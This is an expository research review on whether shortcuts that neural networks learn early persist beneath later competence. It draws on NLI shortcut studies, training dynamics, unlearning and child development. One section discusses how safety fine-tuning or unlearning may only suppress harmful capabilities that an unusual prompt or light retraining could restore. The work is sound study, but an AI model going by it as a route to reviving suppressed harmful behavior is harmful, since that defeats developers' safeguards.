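# Whether early shortcuts survive beneath later competence in trained models

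## Shortcuts, general competence and training checkpoints

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. Many networks first learn a crude way of doing a task and only later learn one that works in general. The crude way is a shortcut if it is a simple rule that gives the right answer on most training cases but fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines the term similarly and points to related problems in education and comparative psychology. General competence is the ability to give the right answer even in cases where the shortcut fails.

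A well-studied example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor." A network can get this right by working out who did what to whom, or by using a much simpler rule, which is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. With the simpler rule, the network also answers yes for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", where the correct answer is no.

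McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS out of pairs like these. They also found that MNLI, a standard training set for the task, contains 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weaker evidence against the rule than they look, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks. A network can handle those with another simple rule (an unmatched "not" means contradiction) and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

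The best model tested was BERT, a language model from Google. It scored 84% on ordinary MNLI items and 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT's errors were systematic. It was almost always correct on the HANS items where the overlap rule gives the right answer. People made a different kind of mistake. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and scored nearly the same whether the right answer was yes or no.

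BERT probably has the grammatical information it needs for HANS, because it does well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI did too little to train BERT to use this information. When they added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training set, about 8% of its size, BERT did very well on HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of the omitted types correctly and got others wrong.

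The problem has persisted since 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training still scores only about 1 to 10% on the HANS cases where the overlap rule and its close relatives fail. Among the corrective methods that preserve performance on the easy cases, the best raises this to between 19 and 55%, depending on the type of case. The evidence for much larger models is less direct. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures MNLI scores after every noun is removed, which should ruin most of the inferences. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept between 36 and 56% of their above-chance performance, compared with 72% for RoBERTa, an older and smaller model fine-tuned on the task. Part of those scores therefore comes from something other than a full reading of the sentences, though not necessarily from a shortcut, because the remaining words hold some real evidence and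 a model may have memorized test items.

An early strategy is the first way a learner solves a task, whether or not it is a shortcut. A conflict case is an input on which the early strategy and the later one give different answers. The example with the doctor and the president is a conflict case. The banker example is not, because a network that parses the sentence and a network that matches words give the same answer on it.

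### How training works and where one can look inside it

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. At each step it computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss. For a weight *w*, a loss *L* and a small step size η, the update is

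w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w.

This formula does not reward a model for having the right reasons for its answer. If the overlap rule already gets most examples right, only the few it gets wrong push the model toward something better.

Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the data keep it large. In its simplest form the update becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w,

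where λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight that no longer helps with anything then fades, but it may fade slowly. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an idle weight needs about 69,000 steps to lose half its size. So a strategy that has fallen out of use can stay in the weights for a long time even when there is a steady pressure against it.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text, usually by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from those before it. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on a narrower set of examples. The BERT model in the HANS experiments was pretrained on a large amount of text, then fine-tuned on MNLI. Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and stop undesired behavior.

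A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Because each checkpoint is a complete working model, researchers can give the same test to a network at different stages of its training. Some developers publish their checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, saves one at least every 1,000 training steps and has released 267 for a single model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

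Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, followed BERT through fine-tuning on MNLI and found that accuracy on ordinary items levels off early, while accuracy on several kinds of HANS conflict case starts to climb much later. A checkpoint saved when ordinary accuracy levelled off would therefore rely on the shortcut, while a later one would have a fair amount of general competence, even though their ordinary scores would be almost the same.

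Checkpoints show when a behavior changes. Researchers find out which parts of the model produce it by looking for a subnetwork, or circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts that carries out an identifiable computation. In BERT and its successors, the natural parts to study are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and the feed-forward layers between them, which process each position separately. Ablation means switching off a part to see what it contributes. Bhaskar and colleagues did this by replacing a head's output with its average over the training data. The rest of the network still receives a typical signal from the head, but one with no information about the current sentence. If the answers stay the same, the head was not needed for them.

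### Why simple strategies tend to come first

The order of learning is clear in language models. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes models that first predict words by their overall frequency, then from the single word before, and later with more nuance. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by generating artificial text that matches real text in how often each token follows another but is otherwise random. They gave this text to successive checkpoints of the Pythia models, a public family of language models. The loss on it fell at first, as it should if the models were learning only these pair statistics. It then rose because the models had begun to predict structure that the artificial text lacks. Late in training it fell again, as the models became able to infer a passage's unusual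 statistics from its earlier tokens.

The same stages appear in very different models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models of three designs, with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They measured how well three crude quantities predict the probability a model gives to a word: the word's frequency, how often it follows the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the height of the frequency stage, these quantities account for 86 to 98% of the variation in that probability, depending on the model. The share then drops, most in the largest models, but never falls below half. Even late in training, the models rely too heavily on word frequency.

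Part of the reason lies in the data. Word frequency helps with nearly every prediction a language model makes, while a rule about relative clauses helps with few of them, and the MNLI counts are similarly lopsided. Another explanation comes from the geometry of the loss. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive that a broad class of networks learns in stages, moving from simpler solutions to more complex ones. "Simplicity bias" is the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions first. In this theory, a solution is simple if a network with few units (neurons, attention heads or the like) could express it.

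The argument starts from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to lower loss. Training nearly stalls around them. If a network with one unit has reached its lowest possible loss, adding a second unit with all its weights at zero typically turns that solution into a saddle. For many kinds of unit, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, but it could reach a lower loss by using the new unit. A large network therefore contains a series of saddles, one for each smaller network inside it.

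Whether training visits them in order depends partly on the size of the starting weights. When these are very small, different parts of the solution grow at very different speeds. In a linear network, the weights along each direction grow roughly as e^(st), where *s* measures how strongly that direction of the input correlates with the right answer. Take two directions with strengths 2 and 1 that both start at 0.001. By the time the stronger one has grown to 1, the weaker has reached only about 0.03, and the network behaves as if it had learned only the stronger one. In simplified versions of attention, the gap is between units and is even larger. If growth follows dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 while another that started at 0.001 is still near 0.002. The loss curve then looks like a staircase, with a long flat stretch before each new part of the solution is learned.

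The theory's predictions hold up in simulation. When Zhang and colleagues gave all directions in a linear network the same strength, all the flat stretches except the first disappeared. However, the theory is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The analysis of how learning moves from saddle to saddle covers only two-layer networks, and networks with large random starting weights generally do not show the staircase. The theory also does not establish that matching words takes fewer units than parsing a sentence, though that is a reasonable guess and fits the late rise of BERT's HANS scores.

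Older experiments found that ease of learning affects which features a network relies on, as well as the order in which it learns them. For *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of binary digits that contained two cues to the right answer, one easy to extract and one that required a more complex calculation. The networks relied on the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard cue was right 90% of the time. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme version, in which every feature predicts the answer perfectly and the network uses only the simplest. Scrambling that feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference.

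Easy features also dominate a network's internal representations, even when it has learned the hard ones just as well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, until both answers were perfect on new data. The easy feature still accounted for far more of the activity in the last layer before the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the shares at over 50% of the variance for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it, so learning order is only part of the cause. Because the two features mattered equally to the output in these experiments, finding a large trace of an early strategy in a trained network's activity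 does not mean that the strategy plays a large role in its answers.

A model does not always replace an early strategy with a better one, either. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model on 100 million words. At successive checkpoints, they tested whether it assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones in 67 categories of grammar. In 24 categories, the model assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences early on and still did so at the end. In nine others, it did so early on but not at the end. The researchers suspect that common word pairs cause some of the lasting errors, because an ungrammatical question can open with a very frequent pair such as "What is". The model was small and, as they acknowledge, some of the test sentences are poorly matched, so the counts are rough.

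### The question for safety fine-tuning

When a network has got past its shortcut and answers the conflict cases correctly, its answers alone do not show what happened to the word-matching rule. During training, the rule may have been erased, outcompeted, suppressed or reused as part of the better method.

Whether an early shortcut survives is mostly a scientific question when the shortcut concerns grammar, but it becomes a practical one when the early strategy is dangerous. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue all sorts of text, including abuse, fraud and instructions for doing harm. Safety fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much shorter. If the model then refuses harmful requests in testing, its developers know that its behavior has changed on requests like the ones they tried, but they don't yet know whether the mechanism behind the old behavior is gone. If it is intact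 and later training only suppresses it, an unusual request or a little further training might bring the old behavior back.

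## What it means for an early strategy to survive

Suppose a network once answered every sentence pair by matching words, and now gets the pair about the doctor and the president right. One of four things may have happened to the word-matching rule. It is *erased* if its machinery is gone and relearning it would take as long as it takes a network that never had it. It is *outcompeted* if it still pushes toward "yes" whenever the words match, but a stronger signal from sentence structure usually outweighs it. It is *suppressed* if it is intact but something learned later holds it back, perhaps only in some contexts. It is *reused* if the better method now takes its parts as inputs. That method might first check which words match, then whether they play the same roles.

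Outcompeted and suppressed strategies are easy to confuse. An outcompeted strategy still contributes to the output on every input, but a stronger one outweighs it, so bringing it back requires weakening the stronger one. A suppressed strategy is blocked before it reaches the output, so it has no effect until the block fails or is removed.

Work on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, draws similar distinctions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: behavioral suppression, where the model only stops producing the outputs; weakened internal representations; and true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioral suppression. *Position* (2026) also uses the retrained model as the standard, and argues that making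 an output less likely, overwriting an answer or teaching a refusal is not deletion.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard for erasure. Knowledge is concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back with no change to the weights, and erased if none can. Two common unlearning methods meet this standard, although, according to the paper, light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Under the stricter definition above, knowledge was not erased if the model regains it faster than a model that never had it could learn it.

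The retrained model is a good standard for a set of documents because a developer can leave the documents out and train again. This standard is harder to apply to an early shortcut, because a second network trained on the same data would probably learn the same shortcut. The comparison has to be with a network trained on data in which the cue predicts nothing.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do when pushed to, while a disposition is what it tends to do unprompted in given circumstances. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a different prompt might succeed.

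Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call dispositions "propensities" and give the two ideas different mathematical forms. Both use the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any score into a probability. For a capability of strength θ and a task of difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where *a* sets how sharply success depends on capability. More capability never hurts. With a propensity, a model can have too much or too little, so success requires θ to lie in a band between a lower limit *b*₁ and an upper limit *b*₂:

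P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

If the upper limit goes to infinity, this becomes the capability formula. One example is a model that prefers red things and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The same preference can therefore change the model's choice in one situation and have no visible effect in another. In experiments on six families of models, estimates of propensity from one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone.

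On the simplest account of dispositions, a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the standard counterexamples, such as a fragile glass in packing material, which would not break if struck but which most people would still call fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition, and a suppressed strategy is much like the packed glass. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. Both sides agree on what would happen with and without the packing. Similarly, a useful answer to whether a model "still has" a bad disposition after safety fine-tuning specifies the circumstances in which the model would show it.

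Two other counterexamples show how testing for a disposition can mislead. A *mimicker* makes an object seem to have a disposition it lacks. A Styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will seem fragile if someone who hates the sound it makes tears it apart whenever it is struck. A *fink* changes the disposition during the test, for example by making a dead electrical wire live just as a conductor touches it. Retraining a model to find out whether a behavior has survived carries the fink's risk, because the retraining may create the behavior.

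A model can also keep a capability after losing the tendency to use it. A model that has to recognize abusive messages needs much of the knowledge required to write them, so finding that knowledge in the model is weak evidence that it is inclined to write them.

### A toy model

Take a model that chooses between two answers using a general signal *g* and a shortcut signal *s*. Each signal is +1 when it favors the right answer and −1 when it does not. The score for the right answer, and the probability the model gives it, are

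z = 4g + 1s and p = σ(z).

When the signals agree, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. In a conflict case, the score is 4 − 1 = 3 and the probability is 0.953. The model is right both times, so a test that only counts right answers would miss that the shortcut still affects the output. If an unusual input, perhaps a very long sentence, cuts *g* to a fifth of its strength, the score in a conflict case becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the probability drops to 0.45. The model then follows the shortcut, even though the shortcut is no stronger than before.

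This formula describes the outcompeted case, and small changes to it give the others. If the shortcut is erased, the score is 4g. For suppression, *s* is multiplied by (1 − b), where *b* is a brake that equals 1 on familiar inputs and 0 on unusual ones. For reuse, the general signal is built from the shortcut, as g = r · s, where *r* is −1 when the sentence structure shows the shortcut to be wrong and +1 otherwise. The table gives the probability of the right answer in a conflict case. The unusual input reduces the general signal to a fifth of its value and, in the suppression case, sets *b* to 0.

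| Fate | Score | Familiar input | Unusual input | Familiar input, shortcut's parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 4g | 0.982 | 0.690 | 0.982 |
| Outcompeted | 4g + s | 0.953 | 0.450 | 0.982 |
| Suppressed | 4g + (1 − b)s | 0.982 | 0.450 | 0.982 |
| Reused | 4rs | 0.982 | 0.690 | 0.500 |

On familiar inputs, a model behaves the same whether it has suppressed a shortcut or erased it, and removing the shortcut's parts doesn't change that behavior. The two cases differ only on unusual inputs. If removing the shortcut's parts also makes the general method fail, the general method reuses those parts.

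Further training on the usual log loss, −ln p, may strengthen an outcompeted shortcut, even though the shortcut does harm in every conflict case. Each example moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to (1 − p) · s, so examples that the model already gets right with high confidence have little effect individually, but there may be many of them. Suppose the signals agree in 95% of the training examples. Those examples push the shortcut's weight up by 0.95 × 0.0067, or about 0.0064, while the conflict cases push it down by 0.05 × 0.0474, or about 0.0024, so the shortcut gets slightly stronger. At these weights, it would weaken only if conflict cases made up more than 12% of the data.

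Once the general weight is large, the upward and downward pushes on the shortcut's weight cancel when it reaches ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5. A model that learned only the shortcut would give it a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. So a shortcut learned first keeps roughly half its weight after the model learns the better strategy. Its share of the total weight still shrinks, but slowly, because the general weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. Raising the general weight from 4 to 8 takes about 55 times as much training as reaching 4 did. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) derives the same behavior for linear classifiers, where the weight on a misleading feature, relative to the weight on a reliable one, may shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, with t being training time.

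The shortcut also slows the learning of the general signal that replaces it. When agreeing cases make up 95% of the data, a model that has learned only the shortcut gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 in those cases and 0.05 in conflict cases. Its average remaining error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a model that has learned nothing, so the general signal starts to grow at 19% of the speed it would have without the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives this factor as 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of agreeing cases. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a more extreme case. A network with 500 hidden units learned to use both features of a simple two-dimensional dataset, but when the points were shifted slightly so that one feature was sufficient, training produced a network that ignored the other.

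The toy model assumes that, during training, the general signal is always right, both signals have constant strength, unusual inputs never appear, and there is no weight decay. Real networks satisfy none of these conditions exactly. The toy model shows that an outcompeted shortcut can persist under ordinary training, but not how often one does.

### How fast an idle strategy fades

A shortcut that a later mechanism outcompetes still affects the loss, so gradients from the training data can keep its weights from shrinking. But if a later mechanism suppresses the shortcut completely on every training input, its weights receive zero gradient from the loss, and only weight decay changes them.

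With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both plausible for pretraining, an idle weight halves in ln 2 / (0.0003 × 0.1), or about 23,000 steps, and about 5% of it is left after 100,000 steps. A long pretraining run could therefore nearly erase an idle strategy. Weight decay seems to do this in grokking, where a small network's general solution replaces a memorized one late in training. Fine-tuning shrinks idle weights much more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same decay, an idle weight shrinks by 0.1% in 1,000 steps and would take nearly 700,000 steps to halve.

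These figures assume a constant learning rate and an optimizer that multiplies the decay by the learning rate, as AdamW does. Many runs lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay further. But if a strategy works through the product of two idle weights, its effect halves in half the time. More importantly, new learning can overwrite the same weights, which may destroy an old strategy much faster than decay would. The calculation therefore shows only that passive decay won't erase anything during short fine-tuning.

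### Testing survival from behavior

Nobody has the formula for a real network, so researchers have to infer an early strategy's fate from tests. Conflict cases are the obvious first test, though a model can pass them under any of the four fates. The model's probabilities are more informative than its answers, because an outcompeted shortcut should lower its confidence in conflict cases, as it does in the toy model. But conflict cases are also rarer in training and often harder, and either difference could lower the model's confidence even if no shortcut remains.

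Experimenters can test whether an old strategy survives in people by adding time pressure. If hurried people give more of the old answers, the old strategy may still be running, with a slower one normally overriding it, or they may be making a crude guess unrelated to the old strategy. A standard language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the closest equivalents are to read an answer out of a middle layer or to cut short the model's written reasoning. In either case, the answer may come from an unfinished run of the general method rather than from a surviving shortcut.

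Testing a model in a new context avoids some of these problems. Psychologists change the context in return-of-fear tests, and for a language model the new context can be a strange prompt, another language or a long conversation. If a specific old behavior returns with no change to the weights, the mechanism for it must have been there all along. But the behavior may only resemble the old one, because the new prompt described or demonstrated it or confused the model into similar errors. If no old behavior returns, that result applies only to the contexts tested.

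Savings, the faster relearning of something apparently lost, can reveal traces that no prompt brings out. But a learner may pick something up quickly either because it once knew it or because it knows a lot of related things. Only a comparison with a learner that never had the behavior can distinguish these explanations, so the comparison matters more here than anywhere else.

Without a control, fast learning can be mistaken for the trace of a forgotten language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training speech-recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. Models that went from German to French lost their German almost completely: by the end, the part of the model that writes out the words did about as well with scrambled input as with real German speech. When the researchers trained these models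 on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only learned French. They also beat models that had gone from English to French by 12.8%, so the advantage did not come simply from having switched languages. But the German-first models had also reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than models that started with French, even though they had never been trained on French before.

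Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made an even closer comparison. He trained a small language model on invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. A control copy was trained on the same names and answers, but never paired, and a third copy was trained on a wrong answer to each question. All three then trained on a stream of new facts until the old ones were partly forgotten. The copy that had learned the facts relearned them faster than the control in all three repetitions, while the copy trained on wrong answers had no detectable advantage.

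The saving was small, about 0.7 of an update step, or 18% of what it took to teach a completely new fact. The learned facts were also not fully forgotten, since they still had an edge when relearning began. The saving remained when Zhou adjusted statistically for that edge, but the only training recipe that nearly removed the edge also wrecked the model. Zhou's result is therefore good evidence of savings for partly forgotten facts in one model, but it does not show what happens after complete forgetting.

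The choice of retraining data also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered a forgotten fact after training on sentences that had the same format as the fact but were about other people or things. Training on sentences about the fact's actual subject in a different format did not restore it. Since the sentences that restored the fact did not contain it, the models must still have held some of it. A researcher who had tried only the second kind of data might have concluded that the fact was gone.

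### Testing survival from the inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is decodable, but this does not show that the network uses it.

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) fine-tuned BERT on 16,000 MNLI examples. The model's own answers to the HANS conflict cases stayed at chance, but a probe on one of its last layers, trained with the correct labels, got 72% of them right. BERT may hold the information it needs without using it, as McCoy and colleagues concluded, or the probe may have learned much of the distinction from its labels. An unsupervised probe, which looks for an internal difference between a statement and its negation without seeing any labels, stayed near 50%. The supervised scores were also erratic, at 61%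 before any fine-tuning, 70% after 1,000 examples and 58% after 8,000. In this experiment the unused information belongs to the better strategy, but a probe that finds an old shortcut in a competent model could likewise have learned much of it from the labels.

Probes, like savings tests, are more useful when the control is a model that never had the early training. Plantinga and colleagues trained probes to identify German speech sounds and compared German-first models with models that had learned only French. The German-first models' advantage was largest in the first four of the twelve layers that process the sound and undetectable in the last four. English-first models had some of the same advantage, so part of it was not specific to German.

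Ablation tests whether a model is using a strategy, not whether the strategy is still present. Switching off the parts of a suppressed strategy changes nothing because they aren't affecting the output, so the researcher has to find and disable whatever is suppressing it. Ablation can also have no effect because another part of the model has taken over the job, and when it does have an effect, the cause may be general damage to the model.

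Ablating one part of a network at a time works badly if the shortcut is spread across several parts. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on pictures with a cue that usually gave away the answer, such as a digit blended into one corner. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on these pictures and the others on pictures where the cue was useless. No single block accounted for all the accuracy lost to the shortcut. By one measure, the blocks' separate contributions usually added up to more than the total loss, and by another they added up to less. Early blocks mostly encoded the misleading cue, while later ones mostly lost the features that the network needed without it. Language models may distribute their shortcuts differently.

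Researchers can also isolate a subnetwork instead of removing it, by switching off everything else and checking whether what remains carries out the old strategy. Success shows that the network contains the strategy, but not that the strategy influences the answers when the whole network is running. A large network also has an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so a search for one that matches words may in effect build it. Running the same search on a network that never learned the shortcut would show how much of the result comes from the search itself.

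Finally, researchers can swap weights between checkpoints or between models with different histories, and see whether the old behavior, or the head start in relearning it, moves with them. But layers adapt to one another, so a transplant can fail simply because the combined layers don't work together. Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between their German-first and French-only models, then trained on French for 2,000 steps so that the joined layers could readjust, before teaching both models German. Exchanging the earliest layers left the smallest difference in learning speed between the two models, which suggests that those layers held much of what made German faster to learn. The researchers think these layers lasted because the model came to rely on them for French, while training overwrote the higher ones. If so, later training can reuse parts of what a network learns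 first and erase other parts.

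## How old strategies persist in children and adults

Children also start with crude strategies, and psychologists have studied what becomes of them for about a century. For much of that time, the leading account was the stage theory of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children reason in one characteristic way for several years and then reorganize their thinking into another. In one of his best-known tests, a child sees two equal rows of counters, and the experimenter then spreads one row out. Most preschoolers say that the longer row now has more. A few years later, nearly all children say that the number hasn't changed. On a strict reading of the theory, the new way of reasoning replaces the old one.

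The American psychologist Robert Siegler set out his overlapping waves theory in the 1996 book *Emerging Minds*. In this theory, a child has several strategies for the same task at any one time, and learning mostly changes how often the child uses each of them. Crude strategies are common at first and become rarer as the child uses better ones more often. Plotted against age, each strategy's frequency rises and falls like a wave, and the waves overlap for years.

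### Several ways of adding at once

Siegler's main example was single-digit addition. A child adding 3 and 5 can count out three fingers, then five more, and count all eight. She can count on from the larger number, saying "six, seven, eight." She can also remember that the answer is 8, work it out from a sum she knows better, such as 4 + 4, or guess. Most young schoolchildren use at least two or three of these methods in the same week.

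Averaging answer times had hidden this variety. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman reported that first graders' answer times rose by about 400 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, as expected if they always counted on from the larger one. Siegler found the same pattern in 1987 when he averaged over all problems. But he had also asked the children after each problem how they had solved it. They reported counting on from the larger number only about a third of the time, and no child used the same strategy on every problem. The smaller number predicted their times very well when they reported counting on from the larger one, and much less well otherwise.

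Comparing five-year-olds with seven-year-olds shows that a change took place, but not how. To study how, psychologists use the microgenetic method, in which they observe the same learners often enough during the change to catch its individual steps, and analyze every trial separately. Researchers do roughly the same with closely spaced model checkpoints, although a child, unlike a checkpoint, learns from being tested.

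In 1989, Siegler and Eric Jenkins published a study of eight four- and five-year-olds who could add by counting everything but did not yet count on from the larger number. The children practiced addition about three times a week for 11 weeks, and seven of them discovered counting on. They usually discovered it on ordinary problems they could already solve, so failure had not prompted the discovery. Afterwards they still counted everything most of the time. In the eighth week, the researchers introduced problems such as 2 + 21, which are tedious to count from one but easy to count on from 21. Children who had already discovered counting on then began to use it much more.

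One of the most consistent findings of microgenetic research is that people return to an older method after discovering a better one. A child may remember the answer to a problem on Monday and count it out on Tuesday. One reason is that a new method takes effort at first, and on small numbers it saves little work. In 1998, Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have done the arithmetic, while still reporting that they had added and subtracted. So children's reports about their strategies, though useful evidence, can lag behind what they do.

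Sanne van der Ven and colleagues tested the wave pattern statistically in 2012. They recorded the strategies and accuracy of 98 children learning single-digit multiplication once a week for eight weeks. In their model, each child had a starting level of strategy maturity and a rate of growth, and could use several strategies at any level, each with its own probability. The model fitted the data, as overlapping waves would predict. Children who began with more mature strategies were also more accurate, and maturity and accuracy improved together. The early methods became rarer over the eight weeks, but the study was too short to show whether they ever disappear.

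### Choosing between memory and counting

In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model in which a child doing addition doesn't need to decide separately whether to remember or to count. Each sum is linked in memory, with different strengths, to several possible answers, some of them wrong. The child draws an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. She says it if its strength is above a confidence threshold. Otherwise she draws again, up to a limit, and then falls back on counting.

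Suppose that for 3 + 5 a child has a strength of 0.40 for the answer 8, 0.20 for 7, and 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10 for three other answers. Her threshold is 0.30 and she allows herself two draws. Only 8 is strong enough to say aloud. She draws it the first time with probability 0.40, and the second time, if the first draw failed, with probability 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. So she answers from memory 64% of the time and counts the other 36%. In general, if *p* is the chance that one draw gives an acceptable answer and *n* is the number of draws, then

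P(counting) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A less cautious child with a threshold of 0.18 would also accept 7. She would say 8 from memory 56% of the time, wrongly say 7 another 28%, and count the remaining 16%. With a threshold of 0.50, a child with the same memories would always count.

Each time a child gives an answer, the link between that answer and the problem gets stronger. If practice raises the strength of 8 from 0.40 to 1.00 and the other answers stay the same, 8's share of the total becomes 1.00/1.60, or 62.5%, and the first child counts only 14% of the time. At a strength of 2.40, she counts 4% of the time. (The full model has an extra step in which the child puts up her fingers and may recognize the total without counting.) The model also explains why children count most on the problems where their memory is least reliable, since on those problems no single answer is much stronger than the rest.

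In this model, nothing changes the counting procedure, which is as intact when the child uses it 4% of the time as when she used it 36% of the time. That doesn't quite match any of the four fates. Counting is inactive on most problems, as a suppressed strategy would be, but nothing suppresses it. The child simply recalls an answer before she starts counting. Counting also produces most of the correct answers she memorizes, so a child who counts badly will learn wrong answers along with right ones.

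Researchers have long disputed whether adults still count to solve simple sums. Groen and Parkman found that adults' answer times also rise with the smaller number, but by only about 20 milliseconds per unit, far too fast for counting in inner speech. They suggested that adults usually remember the answer, counting for only about one problem in 20. If each counting step takes 400 milliseconds, that would add an average of 20 milliseconds per unit. In 1996, Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues found that adults report using methods other than memory on many sums, especially those above 10, and that this explained most of the extra time that larger problems took.

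Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot reopened the question in 2013, when they found that solution times rose steadily by about 20 milliseconds per unit even on sums of numbers from 1 to 4, which adults are thought to know by heart. In their view, practice has made counting so fast that people mistake it for memory. Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell replied in 2018 that the evidence still favors memory. If adults used a general procedure, practice on some sums should make them faster on others, but Campbell's experiments had found no such transfer except on problems like 7 + 0, for which people do use a rule. Researchers have not settled the dispute, but the early strategy survives on either view, in a much faster form if Barrouillet and Thevenot are right or as a fallback if their critics are.

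### Intuitive theories in adults

Counting gives correct answers, so adults have little reason to lose it. Intuitive theories are a harder test of whether old strategies persist, because they give wrong answers. An intuitive theory is a connected set of beliefs about some part of nature that children form before they learn the science. Young children tend to think that things that move by themselves are alive, including the sun but not trees, and that things they can see or touch are made of matter, including rainbows but not air. The question is whether these theories still affect educated adults, who reject them.

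The psychologist Andrew Shtulman has studied this persistence with true-or-false statements that come in sets of four. "Rocks are composed of matter" is true on both the intuitive theory and the scientific one, and "numbers are composed of matter" is false on both. "Fire is composed of matter" is intuitively true but scientifically false, and "air is composed of matter" is the reverse. Psychologists call the first two statements intuitive and the last two, where the theories conflict, counterintuitive. Because all four have the same form, differences in grammar can't explain why some take longer to judge.

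Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gave 65 students 200 such statements from ten fields, including astronomy, evolution, fractions and heat. The students were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in every field, and they took 0.44 seconds longer on them on average. A larger study in 2012 also used 200 statements. Its 150 students had taken an average of more than three college courses in mathematics and science, according to Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* puts the average delay in that study at almost half a second. The conflict between intuition and science appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts tested.

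A delay may instead arise because students know the counterintuitive facts less well, not because an old theory persists. In the 2011 study, they got 47% of the counterintuitive statements about evolution right and 50% of those about mechanics, no better than guessing. Many of them had probably never replaced the intuitive theory in those fields, so their correct answers there are little evidence of a conflict between two theories. In other fields, such as fractions and inheritance, they got at least 70% right.

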